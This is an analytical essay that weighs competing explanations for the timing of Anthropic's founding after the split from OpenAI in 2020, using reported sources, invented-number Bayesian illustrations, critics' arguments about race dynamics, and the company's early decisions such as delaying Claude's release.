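To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an explanation starts with a 50% chance of being right. In a hoop test, the evidence might turn up 95% of the time if the explanation is right and 50% if it is wrong. Finding the evidence raises the chance only to 66% (0.95 ÷ 1.45), but not finding it lowers the chance to 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). In a smoking-gun test, the evidence might turn up 30% of the time if the explanation is right and 2% if it is wrong. Finding the evidence raises the chance to 94% (0.30 ÷ 0.32), but not finding it lowers the chance only to 42% (0.70 ÷ 1.68).

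The table applies both tests to the date of the departure. The choice of tests and the judgements about the results are inferences from the reporting.

| Explanation | Hoop test | Result | Smoking-gun test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The founders expected fast and dangerous progress before they decided to leave | Passes | Talk in 2020 of a deadline, or of computing costs that a newcomer could not afford a year later | No reporter has described any |
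| Governance | A dispute over control remained unresolved when they left | Passes | An offer to stay if OpenAI changed who was in control, followed by a refusal and then the departure | Found, but Amodei expected the refusal |
| Opportunity | The founders lacked something essential in 2019 that they had by late 2020 | Passes for the team and GPT-3, doubtful for money | A message showing that they were waiting for GPT-3 or for the full team | No reporter has described one |

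### Urgency

Urgency can explain the timing only if the founders already expected scaling to work and worried about where it would lead. By the middle of 2020 they had strong evidence that larger models would keep improving, and Amodei had been worried about the consequences for years, so the explanation remains possible. But this is only weak support for it, because Sutskever also believed in scaling and stayed at OpenAI.

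The clearest evidence for the urgency account would be a message from 2020 in which one of the founders argued that they had to leave by a certain date, but no such message is known. It might warn that GPT-4 would cost ten times as much as GPT-3, so a company started in 2022 would never catch up. The discussion of GPUs in the BATNA channel comes closest, but anyone who starts an AI company needs to know how many chips to buy. That discussion would support the urgency account only if the founders thought they could get enough chips in 2021 but not later.

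Roose obtained internal emails and chat records, so he was well placed to find such a message. But its absence from the two summaries of his article is only weak evidence, because they are short and focus on the quarrel, so they could have left it out. Amodei also preferred to hand out printed memos, so some of his arguments from that time may never have been in the emails or chats.

The one hint of a deadline is Long Yue's report that Amodei became increasingly certain he would not stay to develop GPT-4. If he expected scaling to make GPT-4 much more powerful than GPT-3, and distrusted Altman, he might have refused to build it for him. That would be a kind of urgency, because he would have had to leave before the work was done. But he may simply have had enough, and thought the gap between two large projects was a convenient time to go. Long Yue places the remark just before an account of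 how Amodei lost faith in OpenAI's leaders, and doesn't mention any forecast about AI.

The negotiations fit better with a belief that danger was near than with a fear that the market would soon become too expensive to enter. A veto at OpenAI would not have helped the founders enter the market in time. But it could have addressed a fear of dangerous models better than a new company, because it would have applied immediately to the laboratory with the best language model. If Amodei's offer to stay was serious, he was probably more worried about who would control the next models than about missing his chance to compete.

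Urgency and distrust may also have combined. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) summarises Roose's view of Amodei as a man who believes he is building something like the atomic bomb "and must get there before the reckless do". VandeHei finds it unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman. Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged his colleagues to keep it secret. Fearing that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first, Szilard later drafted the letter that led to the American bomb project, and then tried to limit the bomb's use.

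Someone who thinks like this only needs to believe that a person he distrusts may get AGI first, even if he doesn't know when it will arrive. Z Finance reports that Amodei has long feared Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI systems. But VandeHei is describing Amodei's character in 2026, at third hand, and the comparison doesn't fit the company's first plans well, because a laboratory of about 50 people that meant to concentrate on research was unlikely to build AGI before OpenAI. The fear may explain why Amodei stopped helping Altman, but it doesn't show that Amodei expected to overtake him.

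### Governance

The evidence for the governance account is more direct. Amodei named conditions about control, Altman refused them, the group hired lawyers, and seven people resigned. The urgency account could explain the safety veto, because someone who expects dangerous models will want the power to stop them, but it explains much less well why Amodei refused to work with Brockman.

But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Amodei expected Altman to refuse. If a tenant who has already chosen another flat asks his landlord to halve the rent, knowing she will say no, her refusal is not the main reason he leaves. The BATNA channel suggests that Amodei had a nearly settled alternative to staying. If he had already decided to go, the negotiation may have settled little more than the terms.

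Even if a failed negotiation led to the split, that doesn't explain why the negotiation took place in late 2020. Amodei could have demanded a veto in 2019, when he was fighting over the Microsoft contract, or in March 2020, when the executives were attacking each other in their reviews. By the autumn he had new grievances over access to GPT-3, and he may have been worn down. A person who spoke to Amodei told Roose that Amodei saw OpenAI as a farce run by people without integrity. In Long Yue's summary, this person complained of a new crisis every day and said that Altman would do something crazy within 24 hours unless Amodei threw a fit.

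People can put up with this for a long time and then suddenly stop, without any single event to explain it. He had more grievances in 2020 than in 2018, which makes a departure in 2020 more likely but doesn't make December more likely than June. In 2019 he was already discouraged enough to think about leaving, so his distrust can explain the date only if it grew a great deal over the next year or if he had lacked a good way to leave.

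### Opportunity

The opportunity explanation is that Amodei had wanted to leave for some time, and by late 2020 he had somewhere better to go. This explanation involves the team, the models and the money.

The team is the most convincing part of the explanation for the timing. The DeepMind idea involved only one person changing jobs, but a new laboratory needed people who could design, build and study large models, run a company, and deal with governments. Amodei had those people in 2020, and most of them had just worked together on GPT-3, so they had seen how well they cooperated on a difficult project. Starting a laboratory with six colleagues who were willing to resign on the same day was a much stronger alternative to staying at OpenAI than a job at DeepMind.

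Anyone who left in 2019 would also have missed the chance to train GPT-3, then the largest language model in the world, with OpenAI's money and Microsoft's computers. By December 2020 that work was finished, and five of the seven founders had co-written the paper on it. The staff's question about who would train GPT-4 suggests that its main training had not begun. If the seven had waited until it began, they would have had to abandon an unfinished model or stay for perhaps another year or two to finish it. Leaving between the two models let them take their experience with them and avoid helping OpenAI build the next one. This is an inference, and no report shows the founders discussing it.

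The case that money drove the timing is weaker. Hao cites estimates that effective altruism-linked funding for AI safety research rose above $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half as much in the previous seven years. She attributes the increase partly to a growing belief that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had made the risks more urgent. The founders had unusually good access to funders linked to effective altruism. Karnofsky had worked with Dustin Moskovitz's foundation since 2011, and Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors.

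But Karnofsky's connections were just as good in 2019, and the increase in funding came after the founders had resigned. Nothing in the reporting suggests that investors had promised them money before they left, and QbitAI lists money among the things they still had to find. Waiting a year might have made raising money easier. In April 2022, according to Singh, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, more than four times the size of its first. FTX collapsed that November, so a company founded two years later would have been too late for his money, but nobody could have planned for that in 2020.

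Opportunity therefore explains why the founders did not leave a year earlier better than it explains why they did not wait another year. In December 2021 they would still have had the team and probably more willing investors. Their best reasons not to wait were that they no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders and that GPT-4 was the next large project. They may also have worried about being found out. Early in 2020 Altman had accused the Amodei siblings of plotting against him, which they denied, and by the end of the year they were planning a rival company in secret. Seven people could not have kept the plan secret for long, so they would have had a practical reason to hurry that had nothing to do with the pace of AI.

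### Would they have stayed?

If OpenAI had met Amodei's conditions, he would probably have stayed, at least for a while. He had stayed in 2018 because of a promise from Altman, and again in 2019, when he got his promotion. Long Yue also reports that he hoped for a compromise, which suggests he would have accepted one.

The earlier agreements also show why a new one might not have lasted. Amodei felt misled over the first, and the second broke down within months. By the end of 2020 he would have had reason to doubt any assurance that depended on Altman's word. This may be why he wanted to report to the board, which could enforce an agreement even if Altman changed his mind.

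It is harder to judge what the other six founders would have done, because only Dario Amodei's conditions have been reported. Kaplan had suggested a company in 2019 and may have preferred one anyway. Daniela Amodei had her own quarrel with Brockman, which a safety veto would not have ended. But the group needed Dario Amodei to lead it and attract investors, so if he had stayed, most of the others would probably have stayed too, or left separately for other jobs.

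If this is right, OpenAI could have prevented the December resignations by giving up enough control, even if no one had changed their mind about how fast AI was advancing. That supports the governance explanation for the timing.

### Was it a hasty decision?

At least a year, and possibly almost two, passed between Kaplan's suggestion, made sometime in 2019, and the resignations. In that time Amodei considered another employer, tried a more senior job, and set out terms for staying. The group then planned the new company and negotiated its exit through lawyers. If the founders had believed that every week mattered, they could have resigned first and negotiated the documents afterwards.

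The collective decision may have been quicker. If the group came together only towards the end of 2020, as Hagey and Jin write, its members had perhaps two or three months to agree to start a company, bargain with Altman and settle the terms. That is a short time for such a large step, but not reckless for people who knew each other's views from years of working together.

They had given less thought to what the company would become. On the day they left, it had no settled name and no money, and Amodei has since said that they had no idea how it would earn any. They planned for about 50 people, but within five years the company had roughly a hundred times that number. This misjudgment affected the risk they were taking, because a company with thousands of staff and a competing product could speed up its rivals far more than a research laboratory of 50 people.

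The length of time the founders took does not show whether they deliberated enough about that risk. They planned in secret, among people who already agreed about safety and scaling, which was hard to avoid because they could not openly ask their colleagues at OpenAI for criticism. As a result, they had few chances to hear from anyone who thought a new laboratory would make AI more dangerous, and none of the reports describes them consulting such a person before they resigned.

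## Why do critics call the founding an urgent entry into a race?

Some people who also worried about AI thought another frontier laboratory would make things worse. One of them turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic in 2021. Others have since argued publicly that the founders rushed into a race they should have tried to prevent.

Critics often treat three claims as one. They say that the founders felt they had to hurry, that this led them to neglect alternatives such as staying at OpenAI, setting up a research institute or campaigning for regulation, and that the new company made everyone else move faster. Only the first claim bears directly on the date of the founding. A company can speed up its rivals however long its founders took to plan it, and people can overlook good alternatives for reasons other than haste.

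### The charge of "moderate accelerationism"

In 2025 a critic published an essay arguing that the researchers who led Anthropic had acted as "moderate accelerationists", people who speed up AI while offering flawed reasons why this makes it safer. The critic says they did this twice, first by scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. The critic thinks each step brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing the group did later could make up for it.

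Much of the evidence comes from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which reports that after GPT-2, OpenAI's leaders worried that larger models would be more dangerous. Amodei concluded that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but delay releasing it, to give OpenAI a longer lead over less careful developers. Microsoft was about to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, when researchers still considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues doubted that the plan would work, and others argued for growing the models gradually, which they considered more scientific and predictable. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed Amodei.

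This is good evidence that Amodei favoured speed, because he had a slower option and rejected it. It also shows that he could agree with Altman and Brockman about how fast to develop AI while quarrelling with them about almost everything else.

The critic then points out that publishing the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper gave away much of the lead the group had wanted. Anyone trying to stop competitors from catching up would be unlikely to publish the formulas and then a demonstration that they worked. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Researchers at Facebook asked their managers for similar resources and didn't get them.

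Rapid scaling may also have helped OpenAI fund more scaling. In early 2019 Bill Gates was the last important doubter at Microsoft about investing in OpenAI. He wanted an AI model that could digest books and answer questions about them. That April a small group of OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which impressed him just enough for the deal to go through. The critic infers that if the group had scaled its models more slowly, OpenAI might have lost Microsoft's $1 billion and the computers that trained GPT-3.

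On this view, the founding of Anthropic repeated an old mistake. DeepMind attracted early money from people worried about AI, including Jaan Tallinn, then sold itself to Google. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't trust DeepMind under Google, and OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft. The Amodeis left OpenAI because they distrusted it, and their company later took billions of dollars from Amazon. Each time, people who cared about safety responded to a disappointing lab by supporting a new one, which then needed a lot of money and so had to compete. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but Anthropic's founders had seen this happen at OpenAI and had reason to expect that their company might follow the same course.

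The author admits that the essay presents one side, leaves out good things that Anthropic's staff have done, and skips the details of their safety research because the author thinks little of it. The essay also gives Amodei's circle too much of the responsibility, since the author acknowledges that Sutskever officially directed the scaling work and that Radford led it jointly with Amodei. The author also doubts that anyone can ever control AGI well enough to make it safe. If that is right, no safety research could justify bringing AGI closer. A reader who is more hopeful about such research will judge the same history less harshly.

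The case against the founding is weaker than the case against GPT-3, because the rest of the industry had already learned from GPT-3 by the time the seven resigned, and they could not undo that. Critics of the founding have to show what a second company added to the race.

### "We're on a clock"

Hao also provides the most direct evidence that the founders felt they had to hurry. In her account, Amodei took the idea of breaking away first to Kaplan, then to his sister, Clark and a few others. After several discussions, they decided that if they were going to leave, it had to be very soon, because the window for building a competitor was narrowing. A person who left with Amodei told her the scaling laws meant the requirements for training frontier models would keep rising. "So if we wanted to leave and do something," this person said, "we're on a clock."

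The accounts of reporting by Roose and by Hagey and Jin contain nothing like this. But this is very close to conclusive evidence for the urgency account, since it connects the scaling laws to a deadline for leaving. The urgency is also about losing the chance to compete, rather than the approach of dangerous AI.

The reasoning makes sense. If the computing power used in the largest models kept growing tenfold a year, a group would need ten times as much to train a frontier model after waiting one year, and a hundred times as much after two. Better chips would lower the cost of computing, but not nearly that fast.

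The speaker is anonymous and was recalling the decision after costs had soared, so hindsight may have made the deadline seem clearer than it was. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has written that Hao is not a reliable source on the company, but did not dispute this passage in particular. Hao's version also differs from Roose's, in which Kaplan suggested starting the company to Amodei in 2019. Both could be right if Amodei came back to the idea in 2020 and raised it with Kaplan.

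On the other hand, the remark is less flattering to the founders than their public explanations. Someone inventing a noble motive would more likely have said that the world was running out of time than that a competitor would soon be too expensive to build.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a closing window helped set the date. A recollection like this might turn up 30% of the time if the window mattered and 10% of the time if it didn't, because people often find tidy reasons for their decisions afterwards. Finding the recollection would then raise the chance to 75% (0.30 ÷ 0.40). A message from 2020 giving the same reason would raise it further, because its writer could not have had the benefit of hindsight.

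The remark begins with a condition, "if we wanted to leave", so the time pressure mattered only to people who already had a reason to go. In Hao's account, that reason was Altman. Amodei and others had taken their concerns about his behaviour to individual board members. They therefore wanted to leave because they distrusted him, and rising costs gave them a reason not to delay. This also helps explain why they didn't wait another year, which the opportunity explanation doesn't account for well.

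It remained possible to start a frontier laboratory for longer than Anthropic's founders feared, at least for the very rich. Musk founded another laboratory, xAI, in 2023, and it was soon training frontier models. But Anthropic's founders could not have known that in 2020, and believing in a deadline can make people hurry even if the belief is wrong.

### The alternatives they passed over

Even if the founders felt pressed for time, they tried one alternative to founding Anthropic. Amodei set conditions for staying at OpenAI, and he had earlier thought about moving to DeepMind. No reporter describes the group seriously discussing an independent research institute or a public campaign against scaling.

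The critic asks what would have happened if the group had looked at GPT-1, decided that the future was too precious to gamble with, and done everything it could to stop anyone from building larger models. The essay's example of someone who did object is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team. She co-wrote a paper on whether language models had become too big and what risks they posed. Google's leaders objected to the paper, and Gebru lost her job there in December 2020, the same month Amodei resigned from OpenAI.

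The comparison with Gebru can support either side. She showed that a researcher at a large company could argue publicly against bigger models while such models were still a minor interest. But she lost her position, and the companies went on scaling. A founder of Anthropic might reasonably have concluded that protest would achieve little. Critics reply that a few more such protests, from people who had built the world's largest model, would have been much harder to ignore.

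The founders must have known that pushing for regulation was an option. Clark had run OpenAI's policy work, and in 2017 an adviser hired by Amodei had proposed bringing in the US government to help coordinate AI companies. They may have thought that politicians would not listen yet. In 2020 few people outside the field had used a language model, and the founders' warnings would have depended on a trend in a technical paper. This is a guess, since none of them has described weighing a campaign for regulation against starting a company.

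A research institute would have had trouble getting access to the largest models, which the founders considered essential for safety work. This is a better argument against an institute in general than against starting one in 2021. An institute could have begun with smaller models and interpretability, and its staff could have built a company later if they needed one. Urgency is most likely to have narrowed the founders' choices here, because if they believed they had little time, starting with an institute would have meant giving up the chance to compete.

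Hao, another critic, accepts that the founders disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but writes that the split "was also about power". She thinks Amodei wanted more control over AI so that he could develop it according to his own values, and that his company came to differ from OpenAI more in style than in substance. If she is right, another year to think would have changed little, because an institute or a campaign would not have given the founders the control they wanted.

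The 2025 essay puts more weight on self-deception, arguing that clever people who sincerely care about safety keep finding sophisticated reasons to do what they were already inclined to do. It suggests that Amodei doesn't regard himself as reckless because he expects things to go well, even though he puts the chance of a bad outcome at perhaps 10% or 20%. This charge is hard to test because critics can make it against almost anyone with a considered argument. It would be more convincing if the founders had changed their reasons each time one failed but always reached the same conclusion.

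Dubach's main concern in *Two Anthropics* is commerce. He divides the founding thesis into two beliefs: that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded laboratories reach the frontier, and that competition over safety will lead rivals to improve. Dubach thinks the first has held up well, but that the second now conflicts with the company Anthropic has become, which investors valued at $380 billion by February 2026. He is criticizing how the plan turned out, which doesn't imply that money motivated the founders in 2020.

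### ChatGPT and the rumoured chatbot

The best evidence that Anthropic sped up the industry comes from the release of ChatGPT. According to Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter said Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters concludes that without the rivalry, the boom in generative AI "might not have arrived so quickly".

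The story has four sources, which is good support for a claim about what happened inside a company, though it doesn't indicate whether they worked at OpenAI or heard Altman give the order. His reaction is also believable, because Anthropic's founders had built OpenAI's best-known models and he had good reason to take a product from them seriously.

Two weeks is far too short to train and test a large language model. OpenAI must already have had the model and probably much of the product, so the rumour affected when the public got ChatGPT more than what it could do. Anthropic was holding back its own chatbot and had released nothing, but the existence of a capable rival was enough to hurry OpenAI. This is the hardest part for the founders to answer, because it means that a laboratory can set off a race even while behaving with restraint.

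If Anthropic's chatbot brought forward the release of ChatGPT, even slightly, the effects may have been large, because other companies' responses to ChatGPT also came sooner. Hao reports that Google's leaders had declined to follow Dean's advice after GPT-3 and acted only when ChatGPT seemed to threaten their business. They then merged their two main AI laboratories. Mark Zuckerberg came to regret having stayed out and committed Meta's resources, and Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models.

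It is unknown how much Anthropic's founding hastened the boom. If OpenAI would otherwise have released a chatbot in the spring of 2023, the boom began a few months early. If its managers would have kept treating a chatbot as a minor research project, the boom could have begun a year or more early. The 2025 essay's guess is that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. But that guess covers all of OpenAI's work, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and only a small part of the speedup could be due to Anthropic's founding.

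The founding may also have slowed OpenAI down at first. The seven founders had experience training GPT-3, and OpenAI might have finished GPT-4 sooner if they had stayed. Nobody has measured this effect, and critics who consider only the later rivalry leave it out.

By 2026 there was less doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing each other. Reuters quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena compares AI models, as saying that when one releases something, the other can be expected to follow soon. They also raced to go public. Many advisers had expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. Google and several Chinese companies were also competing by then, so the pace would have been fast without Anthropic, though perhaps not quite as fast.

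None of this shows what motivated the founders in 2020. Suppose a baker falls out with her employer and opens a shop across the street. He starts opening at five in the morning to keep his customers, she does the same, and soon every baker in town does too. Her decision led to the early mornings, but they don't show that she left because she was in a hurry. The same competition would have followed even if she had spent three years choosing the premises.

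The later race is more relevant to whether the founders decided well. A group that had studied how rivals respond to new models should have expected a second frontier laboratory to worry the first. Either the founders foresaw this and must have thought the benefits outweighed it, or they didn't and probably deliberated too little. They planned a laboratory of about 50 people, which suggests that they did not expect to threaten OpenAI's business, but by late 2022 a company not much larger had apparently done so.

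### Would it have happened anyway?

For GPT-2 and GPT-3, the critics have a good answer to the founders' defenders, who say others would have scaled language models anyway. Google had invented the Transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, and had far more money than OpenAI, yet its leaders did not commit to training a giant language model even after seeing GPT-3. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion for such a project without a clear idea of its use. Hao came to believe that even in Silicon Valley, only OpenAI would have done it at that time.

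The answer is much weaker for the founding itself. By December 2020 OpenAI had already shown what scaling could do and had Microsoft's support. It was going to train GPT-4 whether or not Amodei stayed. The founders could not have prevented further scaling by not starting a company. At most they could have avoided adding to it, or used their influence to oppose it. Inevitability, a poor excuse for 2019, is therefore a better one for 2021, partly because of what the founders had done in between.

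A related defence of scaling early is that it reduces what researchers call a hardware overhang. If developers stop enlarging their models while chips keep improving, whoever starts again can make a very large jump, leaving society less time to adapt. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic, has written that this effect seems real in hindsight and probably mattered more than the extra safety research that a slower pace would have allowed. Critics reply that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more and better ones. Microsoft built more data centres, and Nvidia increased production. Scaling early might therefore have used up one overhang while helping to build the industry that would create the next.

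Funding raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has responded to the argument that he helped start a race by saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. If he had refused, he says, Anthropic would have taken money from venture capitalists from the beginning, perhaps at a better price. He thinks the founders preferred investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. He hesitated because investing could look like approval, and he discussed it at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping the development of superhuman AI. To him, it isn't obvious that the world would be better if he had declined.

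If Tallinn is right, a shortage of willing investors can't have forced the founders to start in 2021. But Hao's source described time pressure from the growing cost of each new model. It may be easy to raise the first $100 million and much harder to raise the billions needed later.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, has written that he turned down an invitation to invest in the same round because he didn't want to increase the risk of a catastrophe. He did not want to signal that starting another laboratory was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were careful enough to run one. Anthropic had invited several people known for worrying about AI, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. Dai considered whether it might instead have wanted them to watch over the company, but as he remembers it, investors like him would have had no votes because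 a manager would have held their shares.

Dai formed his opinion of Amodei partly from reading "The Big Blob of Compute", the privately circulated memo that contains the earliest statement of the founders' belief in scaling. The memo therefore helped persuade at least one informed outsider not to trust them with scaling. Dai did not mention his refusal in public until about 2023, and the account of his reasons relies on his own recollection. The shares would have multiplied in value hundreds of times, but he says he has no regrets because he finds it hard to know which projects would do more good than harm with the money.

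Tallinn and Dai disagree mainly about what an early investor provides. If it is only money, Tallinn would have achieved nothing by refusing to invest, because the founders could have got the money from someone else. Critics argue that he also lent the company his reputation, which was harder to replace. Many of Anthropic's first employees joined because people they respected on safety seemed to approve, and without those employees the company would have been worth much less. Tallinn concedes that investors with a known concern for safety may have helped with early recruitment, though he isn't sure.

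### The bargain at the founding

A critic who thinks Anthropic accelerated AI might still accept the founding if it made the outcome safer overall. Whether it did depends on how much safer AI would be if the founders developed it and how much risk the extra competition adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful newcomer has a 25% chance of building AGI first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 12% if it does and 20% if a less careful rival does. By entering the race, the newcomer lowers the overall risk from 20% to 18%. But if the added competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises the risk by three points whoever wins, the overall risk becomes 21%, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. If its example also leads rivals to adopt better safeguards, and these cut the risk from a rival's AGI by four points, the overall risk falls back to 18%.

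People who disagree about the founding usually disagree about one of these numbers. Samin asks what difference it makes whether OpenAI's AI or Anthropic's kills everyone in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of comments on AI risk. He evidently thinks the gap between 12% and 20% is close to zero, in which case any speeding up makes entry a mistake. He answers the claim that AGI is coming regardless with "Nope". He thinks the companies can continue only because most people don't know what people who follow AI closely know, which makes informing the public a real alternative to joining the race.

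Those who defend working at the frontier argue that if everybody who worries about AI refuses to build it, only people who don't worry will build it. They think the absence of a few hundred researchers would delay AGI only slightly but would considerably change who makes the decisions. The argument is strongest if safety research advances mainly through experiments on powerful models. It is much weaker if researchers need decades of theory first, because every extra year would then be valuable.

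Critics ask what difference the founders' concern made while they were at OpenAI. The founders worried about GPT-3 more than most of their colleagues did, but they still built it. Even one defender of frontier work concedes that its release brought advanced AI closer without any direct benefit to safety. That is a fair point about 2020, but the founders would reply that they left OpenAI because they could not control its releases.

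Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

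Coxon arrived too late to know what the founders were thinking in 2020. His comparison supports part of their case, since he believes they assembled people who understood the danger better than OpenAI's staff did. But he also describes how that understanding can keep a company racing. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, responded that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A company that considers itself the most responsible will always have that fear as a reason to continue, and the more dangerous it thinks AI is, the more urgent the reason becomes. But the founders could have reasoned the same way in 2018 or 2022, so this reasoning explains why they wanted to be at the frontier much better than it explains why they left in December 2020.

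## Did Anthropic then behave like a company in a hurry?

Anthropic's conduct in its first two years is a more useful check on its founders' explanations than what it did later. After ChatGPT made language models a large business, every company in that business had to move fast, whatever its founders' reasons for starting it, so Anthropic's conduct in 2023 or 2026 is weak evidence of what its founders wanted in 2020. Until the end of 2022, Anthropic had no chatbot on the market and no users to lose, and much of its money came from investors known for worrying about AI. Amodei told Fortune that the founders did not yet know how they would make money. They faced little outside pressure and largely set their own pace.

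If the founders feared that newcomers would soon be unable to compete, we would expect them to have spent those years raising as much money as possible and to have trained a large model early. If they thought dangerous AI was near, we would expect them to have started safety experiments at once and been slow to release anything. The governance account implies nothing about speed, but if they left OpenAI over control, we would expect them to have made a point of using it once they had it, above all in deciding when to release a model.

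### Money, papers and a large model

Soon after Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI, seven more OpenAI employees joined them, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *TIME*. By April 2022 the company had about 40 people. On April 29, eleven months after its first round of investment, it announced a $580 million round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Perrigo reports that Bankman-Fried put in $500 million through FTX, about 86% of the round.

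Anthropic raised the $580 million mainly for computing, since its staff of forty needed far less. If each employee cost $500,000 a year in pay and office space, which is a guess, the whole staff would have cost $20 million a year, and the first round alone would have covered them for six years. Anthropic said it would build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study and improve the safety of its models. This fits the fear of a closing window fairly well, because the company was paying to be near the frontier before it had anything to sell. But few start-ups would have refused such an offer, and Bankman-Fried was an unusually willing investor.

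Most of the research Anthropic had published by then was about safety. Its staff had worked out mathematically how some small language models produce their answers, and had begun to trace the source of pattern-matching in large ones. They had trained large models to be "helpful and harmless", first with simple techniques and then with reinforcement learning, and had released a dataset so that other laboratories could do the same. According to SiliconANGLE, they were also studying scaling laws to find more efficient ways of training, which makes models more capable as well as easier to predict. A company racing its rivals to market would probably have kept the dataset to itself, though publishing also helps a young laboratory recruit.

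Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, about 15 months after the company began. The founders had taken about as long to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at OpenAI, where they already had computers, data and a full staff. Anthropic had also trained other large models before Claude for its experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness. This was quick work, and commercial pressure does not explain it, because no customer was waiting for the result. The speed slightly favours the urgency account, but the founders believed that safety research required large models, so they would have needed one early even for an unhurried research programme.

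### The Claude that Anthropic did not release

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 people and a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. According to Perrigo, he knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he chose to keep testing it internally. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic did not launch Claude until March 2023, as NDTV notes, so it held the chatbot back for more than half a year.

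Amodei said in February 2026 that he had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time for safety work. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) also quotes him calling the choice to hold back "very commercially expensive". He sounded less certain in 2024, when he told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

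He had good reason to doubt it, because the race began anyway. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot, so Anthropic influenced the race even while holding its chatbot back. Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both act selfishly. If both companies had held back their chatbots, both would have had more time for safety work. Only Anthropic did, so OpenAI got the users and the investors' attention.

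This decision fits the governance account better than anything else Anthropic did in its first two years. In 2020 Amodei had asked for a safety veto over OpenAI's new products, and Altman had refused. Less than two years later, Amodei blocked a product of his own. The decision also fits a belief that dangerous AI was near. It fits worst with a fear of being left behind, since a company with that fear would have been unlikely to give up a several-month head start over its main rival.

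But the sacrifice was probably smaller than it looks now. No chatbot of this kind had yet been a great commercial success, so Amodei was giving up an uncertain prospect, and he learned how much it was worth only after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic had also just raised $580 million, so it had the money to wait. Ordinary business caution might have led to the same choice, because a company of 50 people would have struggled to serve millions of users, and a few harmful answers could have ruined its reputation for safety.

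### "Too far ahead for anyone to catch up"

Anthropic's behaviour changed in 2023. A few weeks after Anthropic launched Claude, the technology website TechCrunch obtained a document the company had prepared for investors. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* summarises the plan. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, challenge OpenAI, and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to build a model called "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over the next 18 months, more than it had raised in its first two rounds together.

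The company told investors that such models might begin to automate large parts of the economy. AIwire (2023) quotes the company's conclusion that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The company presumably reasoned that the leaders would earn so much from their models, or get so much research help from them, that their advantage would grow with each generation.

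This is the closing-window argument in the company's own words, and it resembles what someone who left OpenAI with Amodei told Karen Hao about being "on a clock" in 2020. That makes her source more believable, because it shows that people at Anthropic did reason this way. But the document is poor evidence about the founding. Anthropic wrote it after ChatGPT, when the whole industry was talking about a race, and was trying to raise billions of dollars, which gave it an interest in persuading investors that next year would be too late. The deadline was also a long way from 2020. If the founders had expected the decisive models in 2025 or 2026, they could have started in 2022 and still had three years to prepare.

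The forecast has not come true so far, because rivals are still close enough to catch up. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He thought they were also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Perrigo reports that in July 2023 Amodei also told US senators that AI systems able to "create large-scale destruction" might exist as soon as 2025. By then he also had a new argument for releasing models. He said that if careful companies never released any, people would use models from careless ones. That argument would have applied just as well to the chatbot he had withheld a year earlier. The market had changed since then, so competition explains the new policy at least as well as any belief the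 founders brought from OpenAI.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

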